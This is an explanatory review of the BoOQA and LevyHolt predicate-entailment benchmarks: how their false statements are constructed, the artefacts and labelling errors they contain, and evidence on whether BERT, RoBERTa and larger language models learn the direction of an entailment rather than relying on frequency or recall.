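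The quality of the false statements depends on WordNet's links, some of which are faulty. Princeton WordNet 3.1 lists "be" as the broader term for 138 groups of verbs, including "comprise" and "account for". McCrae reviewed these links and judged only one correct. If the program follows a faulty link, the new statement may not be a more specific version of the true one.

### Keeping the false statements false and hard to spot

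An article may report the same event in other words. Open English Wordnet lists "motor" as a synonym of "drive", so if an article says that John motored to IKEA, "John drives to IKEA" is true. The program therefore drops a candidate if its predicate or any WordNet synonym of it occurs with the same pair in the window. This check catches only synonyms that WordNet lists, so it would probably miss "took his car to".

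The program also has to choose the right sense of a word before it looks for narrower terms. WordNet 3.0 lists 30 senses of the verb "go". One of them is "die", which Open English Wordnet illustrates with "The patient went peacefully", and its narrower terms would be ways of dying. For English, the program uses a tool from *Adapting BERT for Word Sense Disambiguation with Gloss Selection Objective* (Yap, Koh and Chng, 2020). The tool pairs the sentence with the dictionary definition of each possible sense, uses a fine-tuned BERT model to score how well each definition fits, and picks the best match.

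On standard tests, versions of this tool scored about 68 out of 100 on verbs, compared with 49.8 for always choosing the most frequent sense. The tool gets roughly a third of verbs wrong, so some of BoOQA's false statements will be based on the wrong sense of a verb. The BoOQA paper reports no such tool for Chinese and instead uses the first sense that WordNet lists, which is usually the most common.

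Rare or odd predicates could also reveal which statements are false. In the earlier set, a candidate only had to occur somewhere in the collection, and the false statements tended to look less plausible than the true ones. BoOQA requires true and false predicates to meet the same minimum frequency. It also groups predicates into frequency ranges, with boundaries from 60 to 100,000, and matches the proportions of true and false statements in each range. If 10% of the available true statements have predicates that occur between 300 and 500 times, about 10% of the false statements should come from that range.

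Each true statement enters the test set with at most two false counterparts. To do well, a model has to score, for example, "John goes to IKEA" above "John drives to IKEA". Both statements have the same participants and the same evidence, so the model can't do this by learning that statements about certain people or companies are usually true.

This rule slightly weakens the frequency matching. The false statements match the predicate frequencies of the pool that the true statements come from, but the true statements that enter the set this way generally have more common predicates than that pool. Some difference in frequency may therefore remain as a clue.

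| | True statements | False statements | Share true (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, development | 21,809 | 36,782 | 37.2 |
| English, test | 21,773 | 36,755 | 37.2 |
| Chinese, development | 18,855 | 31,117 | 37.7 |
| Chinese, test | 19,092 | 31,479 | 37.8 |

BoOQA was limited to about 60,000 statements per English split because results had stabilised by that size. The process is automatic, so it could have produced many more. Most of the models tested could consult up to 3,200 pieces of evidence for each statement, so there are far more possible entailments to check than statements.

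### Why measuring similarity is not enough

To judge a statement, a model retrieves the other triples about the same two participants in the same window. It scores how strongly each one supports the statement and uses the highest score. The sentence that reported John going to IKEA is hidden both when the model judges "goes to" and when it judges "drives to". Otherwise the model could easily confirm the true statement by matching it with its source.

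*Language Models Are Poor Learners of Directional Inference* explains the role of direction by comparing two hypothetical perfect measures, one of directional entailment and one of similarity. The directional measure gives 1 if the evidence entails the statement and 0 otherwise. The similarity measure gives 1 to paraphrases, 0.5 to pairs with entailment in only one direction, regardless of which, and 0 to unrelated pairs.

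The paper counts eight possible combinations of entailments between the evidence and the two statements, and concludes that the measures do equally well in four and the directional measure does better in the other four. But two of the eight are impossible if the false statement entails the true one, because anything that follows from "goes to" must then follow from "drives to". The table covers the remaining six, using invented evidence about John and IKEA. Each cell gives the score for "goes to" (true) and then for "drives to" (false).

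| Evidence | Directional measure | Similarity measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| John travelled to IKEA | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0.5 | Both rank the true statement first |
| John shopped in IKEA | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 | Both rank the true statement first |
| John travelled by road to IKEA | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | Only the directional measure ranks the true statement first |
| John set out for IKEA | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | Neither separates them, but the similarity measure gives both some support |
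| John set out by car for IKEA | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0.5 | The similarity measure ranks the false statement first |
| John criticised IKEA | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | Neither separates them |

The directional measure does better in three of the six cases. In each, "drives to" entails the evidence, but the evidence does not entail it. A narrower statement implies more than a broader one, so it is related to more of the evidence, and a similarity measure counts that as support.

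The similarity measure still ranks the true statement first in two cases, so a model can beat guessing on BoOQA without distinguishing the direction of entailment. High precision is much harder to reach that way, because the precision-recall curve is computed from a single ranking of all the statements. When the evidence is that John shopped in IKEA, the true statement scores 0.5, the same as many false statements about other people and companies, so a threshold low enough to accept it will also accept them.

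If any article contains a paraphrase of the true statement, the similarity measure gives that statement a score of 1 and the problem disappears. Articles seldom repeat the statement exactly. In a filtered version of the earlier set, McKenna and colleagues found exact matches for 597 of roughly 5,100 true statements with two participants. The others required inference, or at least recognizing a paraphrase.

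BoOQA tests entailments well beyond those in a dictionary, even though its false statements come from WordNet. The model has to compare each statement with whatever the news reported, and the useful relation may be between an event and its precondition. For example, someone who is elected must have been a candidate, but no dictionary would list being elected as a manner of being a candidate.

### Calculating the score

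BoOQA's scores are normalised AUCs, with guessing at 0 and perfection at 100. On the English test set, the precision of guessing, ξ, is:

ξ = 21,773 / (21,773 + 36,755) = 0.372

By the formula (A − ξ) / (1 − ξ), a model whose area A under the precision-recall curve is 0.60 would score (0.60 − 0.372) / (1 − 0.372) = 0.363, or 36.3.

Earlier work on predicate entailment used the area where precision exceeds 50%, whatever the share of true items. The same area can represent very different achievements:

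| Test set | Share true (%) | Normalised AUC for an area of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| LevyHolt, directional items | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| BoOQA, English | 37.2 | 36.3 |
| LevyHolt, all items | 21.9 | 48.8 |

The BoOQA paper warns that these scores can be compared but not added or subtracted. If a full model scores 80 and a hypothesis-only model scores 50, the full model doesn't necessarily have 30 points of real ability, because the two may get many of the same items right for different reasons.

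### Testing whether the clues carry over

To measure how well models could judge the statements without evidence, BoOQA's creators trained hypothesis-only models on part of the development set and tested them on the test set. These were RoBERTa models given the word "true" in place of the evidence. The researchers replaced names with types, such as "person", so that the models could not recognise true statements from memory. They also removed statements that occurred in more than one split and kept the training data to about the size of LevyHolt's, a few thousand items.

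They then trained models of the same kind on LevyHolt and tested them on BoOQA. If the models learn clues from LevyHolt that also work on BoOQA, they should do better than guessing.

| Training data | Normalised AUC on English BoOQA | Normalised AUC on Chinese BoOQA |
|---|---|---|
| BoOQA, same language | 51.0 | 84.2 |
| LevyHolt, all items | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| LevyHolt, directional items | 1.1 | 1.2 |
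| LevyHolt, paraphrases and unrelated pairs | 0.8 | 2.4 |

The first row shows that BoOQA has strong artefacts. The Chinese score corresponds to an area of about 0.90, so a model trained on a few thousand Chinese items could do very well without reading any news. The lack of a tool for choosing word senses probably contributed, because a narrower term for the wrong sense will often sound odd. The fall from 78.3 for a hypothesis-only model on the earlier English set to 51.0 suggests that the new safeguards helped. But the two sets also differ in other ways, including the single-participant statements, so frequency matching may not explain the whole fall.

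The BoOQA paper argues that removing the remaining clues would require heavily manipulating which statements the set includes, so the set would no longer reflect the natural range of statements in the news. The paper considers the clues harmless as long as the training data doesn't contain the same ones. The other three rows show that LevyHolt doesn't share them, so someone who trains a model on LevyHolt and tests it on BoOQA can be fairly confident that hypothesis clues from LevyHolt did not produce the score.

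This protection may not extend to models trained on other data. BoOQA's true statements tend to be broader than their false counterparts, and SNLI's entailed hypotheses tend to be vaguer than its neutral ones. A model trained on SNLI might therefore learn to favour broad statements, which would raise its score on BoOQA. The published check covers only LevyHolt, so it can't rule this out. The risk would be greater for models trained on data made with WordNet in the same way as BoOQA, and a large language model might learn the pattern from a few solved BoOQA items in its prompt.

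The check is easy to repeat when the training data are known, since it only requires training a hypothesis-only model on them. It does not detect every kind of overlap, however, because a hypothesis-only model would miss clues that depend on both the evidence and the statement, such as the code words that Feng and colleagues planted in SNLI. Language models' pretraining data may also include the news articles, because BoOQA excludes only the articles from which the entailment graphs were learned.

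### Treating silence as falsity

A program, rather than a person, decided which statements in BoOQA are false. It labels "John drives to IKEA" false because no article in the window reports it, not because an article reports that he took the bus. McKenna and colleagues justify this with the philosopher Paul Grice's cooperative principle, that speakers provide the information a conversation requires. They assume that the news will report the known facts and nothing more, so if journalists had known that John drove, they would have said so.

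But Grice also expected speakers to leave out unnecessary detail, and how John travelled may be unnecessary. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) describes the related problem of reporting bias, where texts mention likely events less often, and unlikely events more often, than they really occur. The absence of a statement from the news is therefore better evidence that it is false in some cases than in others. If the news says that a soldier was killed but never that he was murdered, he probably wasn't murdered, because journalists would have reported it. But John may well have driven to IKEA even if the news only says that he went there.

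Research on databases distinguishes two ways to interpret missing information. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, use the example of a database that lists Marie Curie's citizenships without mentioning Australia. Under the closed-world assumption, she was not an Australian citizen, while under the open-world assumption, the answer is unknown. The closed-world assumption is reasonable for complete records, such as a company's list of employees, but less so for large collections drawn from the web. The open-world assumption never allows the answer "no", which is a drawback for an automatically built test because it needs false statements.

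BoOQA makes a limited closed-world assumption. It treats a statement as false if the program doesn't find it in the news, but only when the news discussed the pair at length and the statement is more specific than something reported. Specific statements are less likely to be true than general ones, which also reduces the risk of wrong labels. But the program can miss a relevant sentence. Razniewski and colleagues note that the best extraction models found only 75% of the relations in one popular benchmark. If the parser misses "John drove to IKEA", that statement stays wrongly labelled as false.

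Some evidence of wrong labels comes from the earlier set. McKenna and colleagues examined 300 statements that were labelled false but that their models had accepted as true, 100 from each of three models. They judged that the text did support 32% of the statements from the model that handled two participants, as BoOQA does, and 17% and 9% of those from the other two. In one case, the news reported that profits fell in the first quarter, and the statement labelled false was that profits declined. These figures do not give the error rate for all statements labelled false, because the sample included only those that a model had accepted.

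BoOQA's synonym check should remove some of these errors, but it can't reliably remove cases like falling and declining profits. The true statement always occurs in the window, so the program would already have dropped any candidate whose predicate WordNet treats as a synonym of the true one. The near-paraphrases that remain are those that WordNet classifies as narrower terms. The direct check for absence from the window also removes very few candidates. In the earlier set, it eliminated 0.1% of them, while 76.8% failed because they never occurred anywhere in the collection. These figures could mean that narrower statements are seldom true or that journalists seldom report them when they are.

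BoOQA's makers did examine a sample by hand, but only to judge whether the statements made sense. The sample had 100 true and 100 false statements in each language, with names replaced by their types. In English, 86 of the true and 87 of the false statements made sense; in Chinese, 87 and 85 did. Most of the true statements that did not make sense resulted from extraction errors, such as "shown at time for time". The false ones that did not, such as "Police recites suspect", often came from a wrong word sense or a narrower term that did not suit the context.

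The paper describes this result as "85%+ correctness", but the check covered only whether the statements were well formed, not whether their labels were accurate. The paper acknowledges that there is no straightforward way to check the labels against so much news. One of its examples of a well-formed false statement is that Mark Zuckerberg "responds in Facebook", made from the true statement that he "says in Facebook". What he said may well have been a response, in which case the label is wrong. True and false statements were well formed at similar rates, though, which suggests that a model can't identify the false ones simply by looking for nonsense.

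The labels of the true statements are safer, since each statement comes from an article. But the rest of the window may not contain enough evidence to support a true statement, and a model that relies on that evidence will then give the statement a low score and lose recall. Extraction can also change an article's meaning. In the earlier set it removed modal verbs, so "may buy" and "bought" both became "buy". If BoOQA's parser does the same, some of its true statements describe events that the articles reported only as possible.

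Because of these errors, even a perfect judge of entailment would score below 100, and nobody has measured how far below. The errors affect comparisons between models less if they lower every model's score by about the same amount. They may affect models unequally, because a model loses precision if it correctly infers a decline in profits from a fall in profits, but not if it misses the inference.

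## Do language models learn the direction of an entailment?

BoOQA's makers built it because they did not believe a result from LevyHolt, the usual test of predicate entailment. A fine-tuned RoBERTa had scored higher on LevyHolt's directional items, which should be the hardest, than on the dataset as a whole. The researchers traced much of that score to artefacts and concluded that RoBERTa and BERT are poor at learning the direction of an entailment. Their evidence is fairly strong for the models they trained but much weaker for language models in general, and larger models have since done better.

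### LevyHolt and its directional items

Each LevyHolt item is a question about predicate entailment. The dataset also includes the reverse of each item, which makes it possible to sort the items into four groups:

| Group | Example | Entailment? | Training items | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way entailments | shopped in → went to | Yes | 251 | 892 |
| The same pairs reversed | went to → shopped in | No | 251 | 892 |
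| Paraphrases | arrived at → got to | Yes | 615 | 1,939 |
| Unrelated pairs | shopped in → fell ill in | No | 3,255 | 9,198 |

The first two groups form the directional subset. A model that measures only similarity should score 0 on it, because "shopped in" and "went to" are equally similar in either order. The other two groups form the symmetric subset, where similarity is enough. They make up 86% of the test items, so a good score on the full LevyHolt set is weak evidence that a model has learned the direction of entailment.

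*Language Models Are Poor Learners of Directional Inference* tested RoBERTa with an existing method that puts both statements into one sentence, such as "John shopped in IKEA, which means that John went to IKEA", and fine-tunes the model to classify such sentences as right or wrong. The researchers tried 100 training settings for each subset and kept the one that worked best on the development items. RoBERTa's normalised AUC was 77.7 on all of LevyHolt, 79.1 on the symmetric subset and 82.9 on the directional one.

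### Where the score of 82.9 comes from

The researchers then trained RoBERTa on one subset and tested it on another:

| Training items | Directional test items | Symmetric test items | All test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional | 82.9 | 9.9 | 24.7 |
| Symmetric | 0.2 | 79.1 | 61.3 |
| All | 46.4 | 84.8 | 77.7 |

The 0.2 is unsurprising, because paraphrases and unrelated pairs contain no information about direction. The 9.9 is more suspicious, because it means RoBERTa could hardly tell paraphrases from unrelated pairs. A model that had learned what entailment is from the directional items should also accept "arrived at, therefore got to" and reject "shopped in, therefore fell ill in".

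A more charitable explanation is that RoBERTa may have learned to judge which of two related predicates is broader, a real skill but one that doesn't help with paraphrases. All the pairs in the directional training set were related, so it had no reason to learn to reject unrelated ones. The BoOQA paper says that the model may have overfitted, or that the two subsets may be different tasks for it.

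Results from a hypothesis-only model make it more likely that the full model was overfitting. Without the premises, RoBERTa still scored 48.9 on the directional subset, close to the full model's 46.4 after training on all of LevyHolt. On the symmetric subset, the hypothesis-only score was more than 20 points lower.

The design of the directional subset helps to explain this. Every pair appears in both orders, so the hypothesis has the broader predicate when the answer is yes and the narrower one when it is no. A model that has learned to recognise broad predicates can therefore do well without using the premise. Broad predicates also tend to be common. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, found that the verbs in LevyHolt's entailed hypotheses are on average nearly four times as frequent in ordinary text as those in its other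 hypotheses.

A model that sees both statements can do better still by comparing the frequencies of their predicates. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, looked up the predicates of the directional test items in Google's counts of phrases in books. They set aside the third of the items where the two frequencies were about equal. Of the remaining 1,192 items, 972 fitted the rule that the rarer predicate entails the more common one, so someone who knew only how common the phrases were could get 82% of these items right. A high score on the directional subset therefore does not require understanding the predicates, although this doesn't prove that RoBERTa used the rule.

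BoOQA's makers also compared paraphrases with each half of the directional subset, asking RoBERTa to rank the paraphrases higher. Similarity helps here, because "arrived at" is closer to "got to" than "shopped in" is to "went to", but a model that also understands direction should do better. To measure the difference, they trained a second version in which every prompt came with its reverse, so that "John went to IKEA, which means that John shopped in IKEA" accompanied the original sentence. The model then had no way to tell which statement was the premise. They repeated the main experiments with three other models:

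| Model | Directional subset | Paraphrases against one-way entailments: ordinary prompts, symmetric prompts | Paraphrases against reversed pairs: ordinary prompts, symmetric prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 82.9 | 26.9, 19.8 | 45.8, 35.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 71.1 | 43.4, 33.2 | 59.4, 49.9 |
| BERT-base | 75.7 | 5.0, 3.4 | 17.8, 11.7 |
| BERT-large | 71.7 | 10.8, 20.2 | 54.9, 37.4 |

RoBERTa-base lost only 7.1 and 10.2 points when symmetric prompts kept it from expressing direction, so most of its score did not depend on direction. The paper calls the difference modest, though it is about a quarter of the score. The loss may overstate how much the model had learned about direction, because symmetric prompts hide which statement is the hypothesis and so remove the hypothesis clues as well. Symmetric prompts helped BERT-large in one comparison and hurt it in the other, which shows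 how unstable training on so few items can be.

### What the BoOQA scores add

These experiments suggest that artefacts inflated the 82.9, but they can't show by how much, since normalised AUCs do not subtract. BoOQA avoids the problem because, as the hypothesis-only checks showed, the clues that models pick up from LevyHolt's hypotheses are almost useless on it. The researchers ran the trained models on the English test set without further tuning, alongside methods that had no labelled training data for the task:

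| Method | Normalised AUC |
|---|---|
| Similarity of BERT encodings, no fine-tuning | 15.9 |
| RoBERTa trained on all of LevyHolt | 25.6 |
| The same with symmetric prompts | 26.2 |
| RoBERTa trained on the symmetric subset | 25.1 |
| RoBERTa trained on the directional subset | 15.1 |
| Entailment graph EGT2 | 26.8 |
| Entailment graph BInc | 29.8 |
| Entailment graph CNCE | 34.5 |

The cleanest comparison is between 25.6 and 26.2, because both models had the same training and test data and only one could distinguish the premise from the hypothesis. That information gave it no advantage. The model did almost as well, at 25.1, without any directional items in its training data. RoBERTa seems to have learned whatever helped it on BoOQA from the paraphrases and unrelated pairs in LevyHolt. RoBERTa-large did no better, at 24.8.

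The score of 15.1 is harder to interpret. The researchers take it as a sign that artefacts had distorted the model's judgements, since it is lower than the score for plain similarity. But that baseline came from BERT. The similarity of RoBERTa's own encodings scored only 4.8, so training on the directional subset did improve RoBERTa's score. The directional training set is also small, with 502 items compared with 3,870 in the symmetric one. It contains no unrelated pairs, so the model was never trained to reject them, although much of what the news reports about two participants will be unrelated to the statement in question.

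Entailment graphs get the direction of an entailment from a different source, news text. As *Complementary Roles of Inference and Language Models in QA* (Cheng, Hosseini and Steedman, 2023) describes, a program collects all the pairs of participants that occur with each predicate in a body of news. If the pairs that occur with "be assassinated in" mostly also occur with "die in", while many others occur only with "die in", the program records that being assassinated somewhere entails dying there, but not the reverse. No one has to label any examples, so the graph can't inherit LevyHolt's artefacts.

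All three graphs beat RoBERTa on BoOQA, although EGT2 did so by less than a point. CNCE's lead was largest among its most confident answers, where high precision depends on getting the direction of the entailment right. In Chinese, the BInc graph scored 39.5, similarity 30.6 and the supervised model 23.1. However, the supervised model was so slow that the researchers limited it to 90 pieces of evidence per statement instead of 3,200.

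### From a failed test to a missing ability

BoOQA's makers reason that if nobody can fine-tune a language model to do a task, we cannot reject the hypothesis that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. They are right not to claim more, because a model may have the knowledge and not use it if the training items can be labelled correctly in an easier way. BERT failed HANS after training on MNLI, for example, but did very well once McCoy and colleagues added suitable items to its training data. LevyHolt has only 251 one-way entailments with their reversals, and a model can learn to label many of those from the hypothesis alone. A model trained on them therefore has little need to learn direction, whatever it already knows.

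The change of domain is another possible reason for the low scores. A model trained on LevyHolt's individual pairs has to judge up to 3,200 pieces of evidence for each BoOQA statement, and only the highest score counts. Suppose it wrongly scores 1% of irrelevant evidence highly. With 100 irrelevant pieces, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An entailment graph is less prone to such mistakes because it has no link between most pairs of predicates.

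A change of dataset does not always lower scores much. The same kind of RoBERTa model, trained on LevyHolt, scored 59.5 on SherLIiC, another predicate entailment dataset, while a model trained on SherLIiC itself scored 51.5. The change of domain could explain why symmetric prompts did not lower performance only if RoBERTa had learned direction in a form that did not transfer to news, since both versions of the model were tested on the new domain. The comparison of prompts is therefore better evidence than the gap between RoBERTa and the graphs.

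The graphs had advantages of their own. Like BoOQA, they came from news text. The BInc graph was also built with the same parser as BoOQA, so its predicates are likely to have the same form as those in the test. BoOQA excludes the articles from which the graphs were learned, but the genre and wording are still similar. RoBERTa, by contrast, learned the task from a dataset made in a different way.

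The graphs do badly on LevyHolt's directional subset, where they should do well if they had won because they capture direction better. BInc, CNCE and EGT2 have raw areas of 54.7, 55.9 and 63.3 there, or normalised AUCs of about 9, 12 and 27. Missing links probably account for part of this, but the ranking also changes, with EGT2 the best of the three on LevyHolt and the worst on BoOQA. The BoOQA paper suggests that the directional test set may be too small to give stable results, and that EGT2 may have benefited from clues it picked up from MNLI.

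Frequency may help the graphs too. In training pairs that Cheng and colleagues took from entailment graphs, the verbs in entailed hypotheses were nearly six times as frequent as those in their premises. BoOQA's frequency matching may still leave the true statements with slightly more common predicates, so a preference for such predicates could raise a graph's score. Making a graph's links symmetric and measuring how far its score falls could show how much direction contributes, but the BoOQA paper reports no such test.

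EGT2 and CNCE also use language models, so the table does not compare language models with methods that do without them. EGT2 uses one fine-tuned on MNLI and on paraphrases. CNCE, the best method on BoOQA, uses one to encode its premises and learns from millions of unlabelled examples. Its success suggests that a language model can help judge the direction of an entailment, given the right training signal.

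### Larger models

The 2022 tests covered only BERT and RoBERTa. In 2023, Cheng and colleagues compared directional inference in graphs and language models on a separate yes/no question-answering task. BERT and RoBERTa again did far worse than the graphs, but GPT-3.5 did about as well as the graphs, and each could answer questions that the other could not.

McKenna and colleagues tested three large models on LevyHolt's directional development items without fine-tuning them. They first gave the models only a description of the task. Then they added four solved examples with short explanations, one of which said that John may have gone to the mall "by other means" than driving. Finally, they replaced the names in the statements with labels such as "location X", which removes most of what a model could have memorized about particular people and places.

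| Model | No examples | Four examples | Four examples, names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 13.2 | 30.0 | 34.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 29.0 | 49.2 | 39.8 |
| PaLM-540B | 23.0 | 60.9 | 48.1 |

(The first column converts the published raw areas to normalised AUC.)

These models were not deliberately trained on LevyHolt's labelled items, so their scores are less likely than RoBERTa's to come from patterns specific to that dataset. PaLM's improvement also illustrates why a failed test does not prove that an ability is missing. Without examples, PaLM did little better than guessing. Four examples about topics such as malls and YouTube can't teach a model the direction of hundreds of other entailments, so PaLM must already have had most of the knowledge it used.

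The model may still have learned only which phrases are common. McKenna and colleagues tested this by replacing each premise with a random one, so that almost no hypothesis followed from its premise. With the names hidden, the models were between 1.6 and 2.0 times as likely to wrongly predict an entailment when the premise was rarer than the hypothesis as when it was more common. The models therefore use frequency even when the predicates are unrelated.

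Frequency doesn't fully explain the models' performance, however. On directional test items where the rule about frequency gives the wrong answer, and with the names hidden, LLaMA scored 34.9, GPT-3.5 35.0 and PaLM 47.3. A model that relied on the rule alone would have done worse than guessing on these items. McKenna and colleagues say that the remaining performance may come from other, undiscovered biases or from a genuine ability to infer. The subset is small, at 220 items. GPT-4, tested on it without examples, did less well, with an F1 of 69.7 compared with 66.7 for always answering yes.

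Two years later, Cheng and colleagues split LevyHolt's directional items in a similar way to test newer models. They scored each model before and after fine-tuning it on inference examples made from entailment graphs. The scores are raw areas, and guessing gives about 50.

| Model | Before: frequency points the right way | Before: wrong way | After: right way | After: wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
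| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 57.2 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 74.0 | 61.7 | 85.2 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 73.5 | 65.0 | 80.8 | 62.2 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 84.3 | 70.6 | 85.3 | 69.7 |

Before any fine-tuning, all four models beat guessing both on items where frequency points to the right answer and on items where it points to the wrong one, the largest by a wide margin. Fine-tuning helped the three smaller models a lot on the first kind of item but hardly at all on the second. Training on ordinary inference data worked no better. After training on MNLI, LLaMA-3-8B's score on the second kind fell from 61.7 to 58.9.

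In *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) made the graph-based training data to stop models from relying on remembered facts. Training on it raised LLaMA-3-8B's score on the directional subset from 66.9 to 73.7 (again as a raw area), but left LLaMA-3-70B at about 77. Given the split by frequency, much of the smaller model's gain may have come from a stronger preference for common predicates, so, as with RoBERTa, more training on directional items did not necessarily teach direction.

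Frequency is an unusual shortcut because it reflects a pattern that also exists outside LevyHolt. Cheng, Wang and Steedman found that broader verbs in WordNet are about three times as frequent as the narrower verbs beneath them. For example, "whisper" entails the more common "talk". A model that relies on frequency will therefore often be right in ordinary use, but it will be predictably wrong when a rare phrase follows from a common one. The experiment with random premises shows that relying on frequency can also produce inferences with no basis.

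Rewriting the premise can improve results without any change to the model. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, had the model rewrite each premise into several versions that it treated as true. The model then judged the entailment for each version, and the method combined the answers. For "John shopped in IKEA", the rewrites might name well-known people and shops they are known to have visited. On the directional subset, this raised GPT-3.5's normalised AUC from 23.9 to 35.5 and Llama-3-70B's from 36.7 to 50.9. The baseline for GPT-3.5 is less than half what McKenna and colleagues reported for a model of that name, so differences in prompts, test items and possibly model version matter at least as much as the method.

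The 2022 finding therefore still holds for BERT and RoBERTa fine-tuned on LevyHolt, but it doesn't extend to language models in general. Large models can often identify the direction of an entailment, but they are strongly biased towards common predicates. Their ability without that bias is uncertain, partly because these studies kept using LevyHolt. *Smoothing Entailment Graphs with Language Models* (2022) describes a more carefully made alternative, ANT, which has 2,930 directional questions based on experts' judgements about groups of predicates.

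*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) examined a related kind of direction, between the meanings of words. It measured how consistently the direction of a relation, such as that from a narrower term to a broader one, appears in the numerical representations inside four models. The highest score was 0.18, for LLaMA on the narrower-to-broader relation. Such low scores are only indirect evidence, because a model could store the direction in a form that this measure misses.

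Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka (2026), in *Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs*, tested directly whether 17 models track the direction of a relation. Each model saw the dictionary definitions of two word senses, without the words, and chose one of five relations between them. It then saw the same definitions in the opposite order. A model that called the first sense a kind of the second should have reversed the relation when the order changed, but the models often failed to do this. Only eight of the 17 models did significantly better than chance over all the relations, although the 17 included GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra.

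These results are a reason not to assume that direction is now trivial for newer models, but they are only indirect evidence about predicate entailment. Only 133 of the 2,332 pairs of narrower and broader senses are verbs, and the scores average over definitions in five languages, including pairs with one definition in Greek and the other in Turkish. Cao and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning and had them answer with a single digit. Models might do considerably better if they could first work through what each definition implies.

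## When the model already knows the answer

BoOQA is independent of LevyHolt but not of language models' pretraining data. Its news articles date from 2017 or earlier, so current models have probably been trained on many of them. *Language Models Are Poor Learners of Directional Inference* explains that these overlaps were left in deliberately, because removing every overlap with such large collections was impractical and would have skewed the test towards news that few outlets covered.

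Recall is also unusually likely to give the right answer on BoOQA. In LevyHolt, a hypothesis that doesn't follow from its premise may still be true. BoOQA's false statements are meant to be factually false, so a model that remembers the news could rank the true statements first without using the evidence. The hypothesis-only check would not detect this, because it replaced names with types such as "person". To separate inference from recall, researchers need items on which recall would give the wrong answer.

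### Swapping in a random premise

In their 2023 study of LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B, McKenna and colleagues tested for recall as follows:

1. Show the model a LevyHolt hypothesis without its premise and ask whether it is true, false or unknown. If the model answers "true", the hypothesis counts as attested.
2. Replace the premise's predicate with a random one that suits the same types of participants, and keep the names. For the hypothesis that George Bush is a politician from Texas, the premise changes from "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" to "George Bush resided in Texas".
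3. Ask whether the new premise entails the hypothesis. The right answer is now almost always no.
4. Compare how often the model wrongly answers "entailment" for attested hypotheses and for the others.

GPT-3.5 wrongly answered "entailment" for 41.3% of the attested hypotheses and 18.8% of the others, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. The researchers found by inspection that 9.6% of the random premises did entail the hypothesis and another 3.8% were unclear. These cases could explain a twofold difference only if nearly all of them involved attested hypotheses.

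An uninformative premise can reveal artefacts as well as memory. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) replaced SNLI premises with "Something is happening" and found that RoBERTa still gave the original label for 51.4% of the "easy" items, which a hypothesis-only model gets right, and 28.1% of the "hard" ones. The gap suggests that RoBERTa used clues in the wording of the hypotheses. LLaMA and PaLM had no training after pretraining in which to learn such clues, so their errors more likely came from pretraining.

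Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true made little difference. Its two error rates fell to 39.0% and 17.6%, but the ratio between them stayed the same.

The researchers then kept the original premises and changed the names. "India exports tons of rice" became, for example, "Sloterdijk exports tons of oatmeal cookies". The change shouldn't affect the right answer, which depends only on the predicates, but the models recognised fewer entailments:

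| Names in the items | LLaMA-65B, recall (%) | GPT-3.5, recall (%) | PaLM-540B, recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | 68.4 | 92.3 | 76.2 |
| Types, such as "location X" | 66.9 | 75.7 | 50.8 |
| Random names that are rare in the news | 63.8 | 66.5 | 58.7 |
| Random names that are common in the news | 53.7 | 55.3 | 52.4 |

McKenna and colleagues conclude that models use names to look up stored facts, and that familiar names make new inferences harder. But the fall in recall overstates how much performance worsened. GPT-3.5's precision rose from 62.4% with the original names to 68.8% with common ones. Since half the items are entailments, these figures imply that its accuracy fell only from about 68% to 65%. The main change was that GPT-3.5 answered yes less often. PaLM's accuracy fell further, from about 74% to 65%.

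### Where memory helps and where it misleads

Asking a model about each hypothesis also makes it possible to split an ordinary test in two. McKenna and colleagues illustrate the split with these pairs:

| Premise and hypothesis | Is the hypothesis attested? | Entailment? | Effect of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google bought YouTube → Google owns YouTube | Yes | Yes | Helps |
| Google owns YouTube → Google bought YouTube | Yes | No | Misleads |
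| Apple owns Samsung → Apple bought Samsung | No | No | Helps |
| Apple bought Samsung → Apple owns Samsung | No | Yes | Misleads |

Relying on memory would give the wrong answer on almost half of LevyHolt's directional test items (829 of 1,784 for LLaMA). The next table gives normalised AUCs for these items and for the rest, including later results from Liu and colleagues, who gave their models no solved examples.

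| Model | Memory helps | Memory misleads | Memory helps, names hidden | Memory misleads, names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 52.1 | 34.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 67.1 | 18.8 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 58.1 | 46.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (Liu and colleagues) | 82.0 | 0.0 | 69.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3-70B (Liu and colleagues) | 81.1 | 0.0 | 70.3 | 2.4 |

A model can score near zero even if it uses more than memory. On items where memory misleads, the right answer is no for every attested hypothesis and yes for every other one, so even a moderate preference for attested statements puts many items whose answer is no at the top of the ranking. The same preference inflates the score where memory helps, so neither column measures the model's ability on its own.

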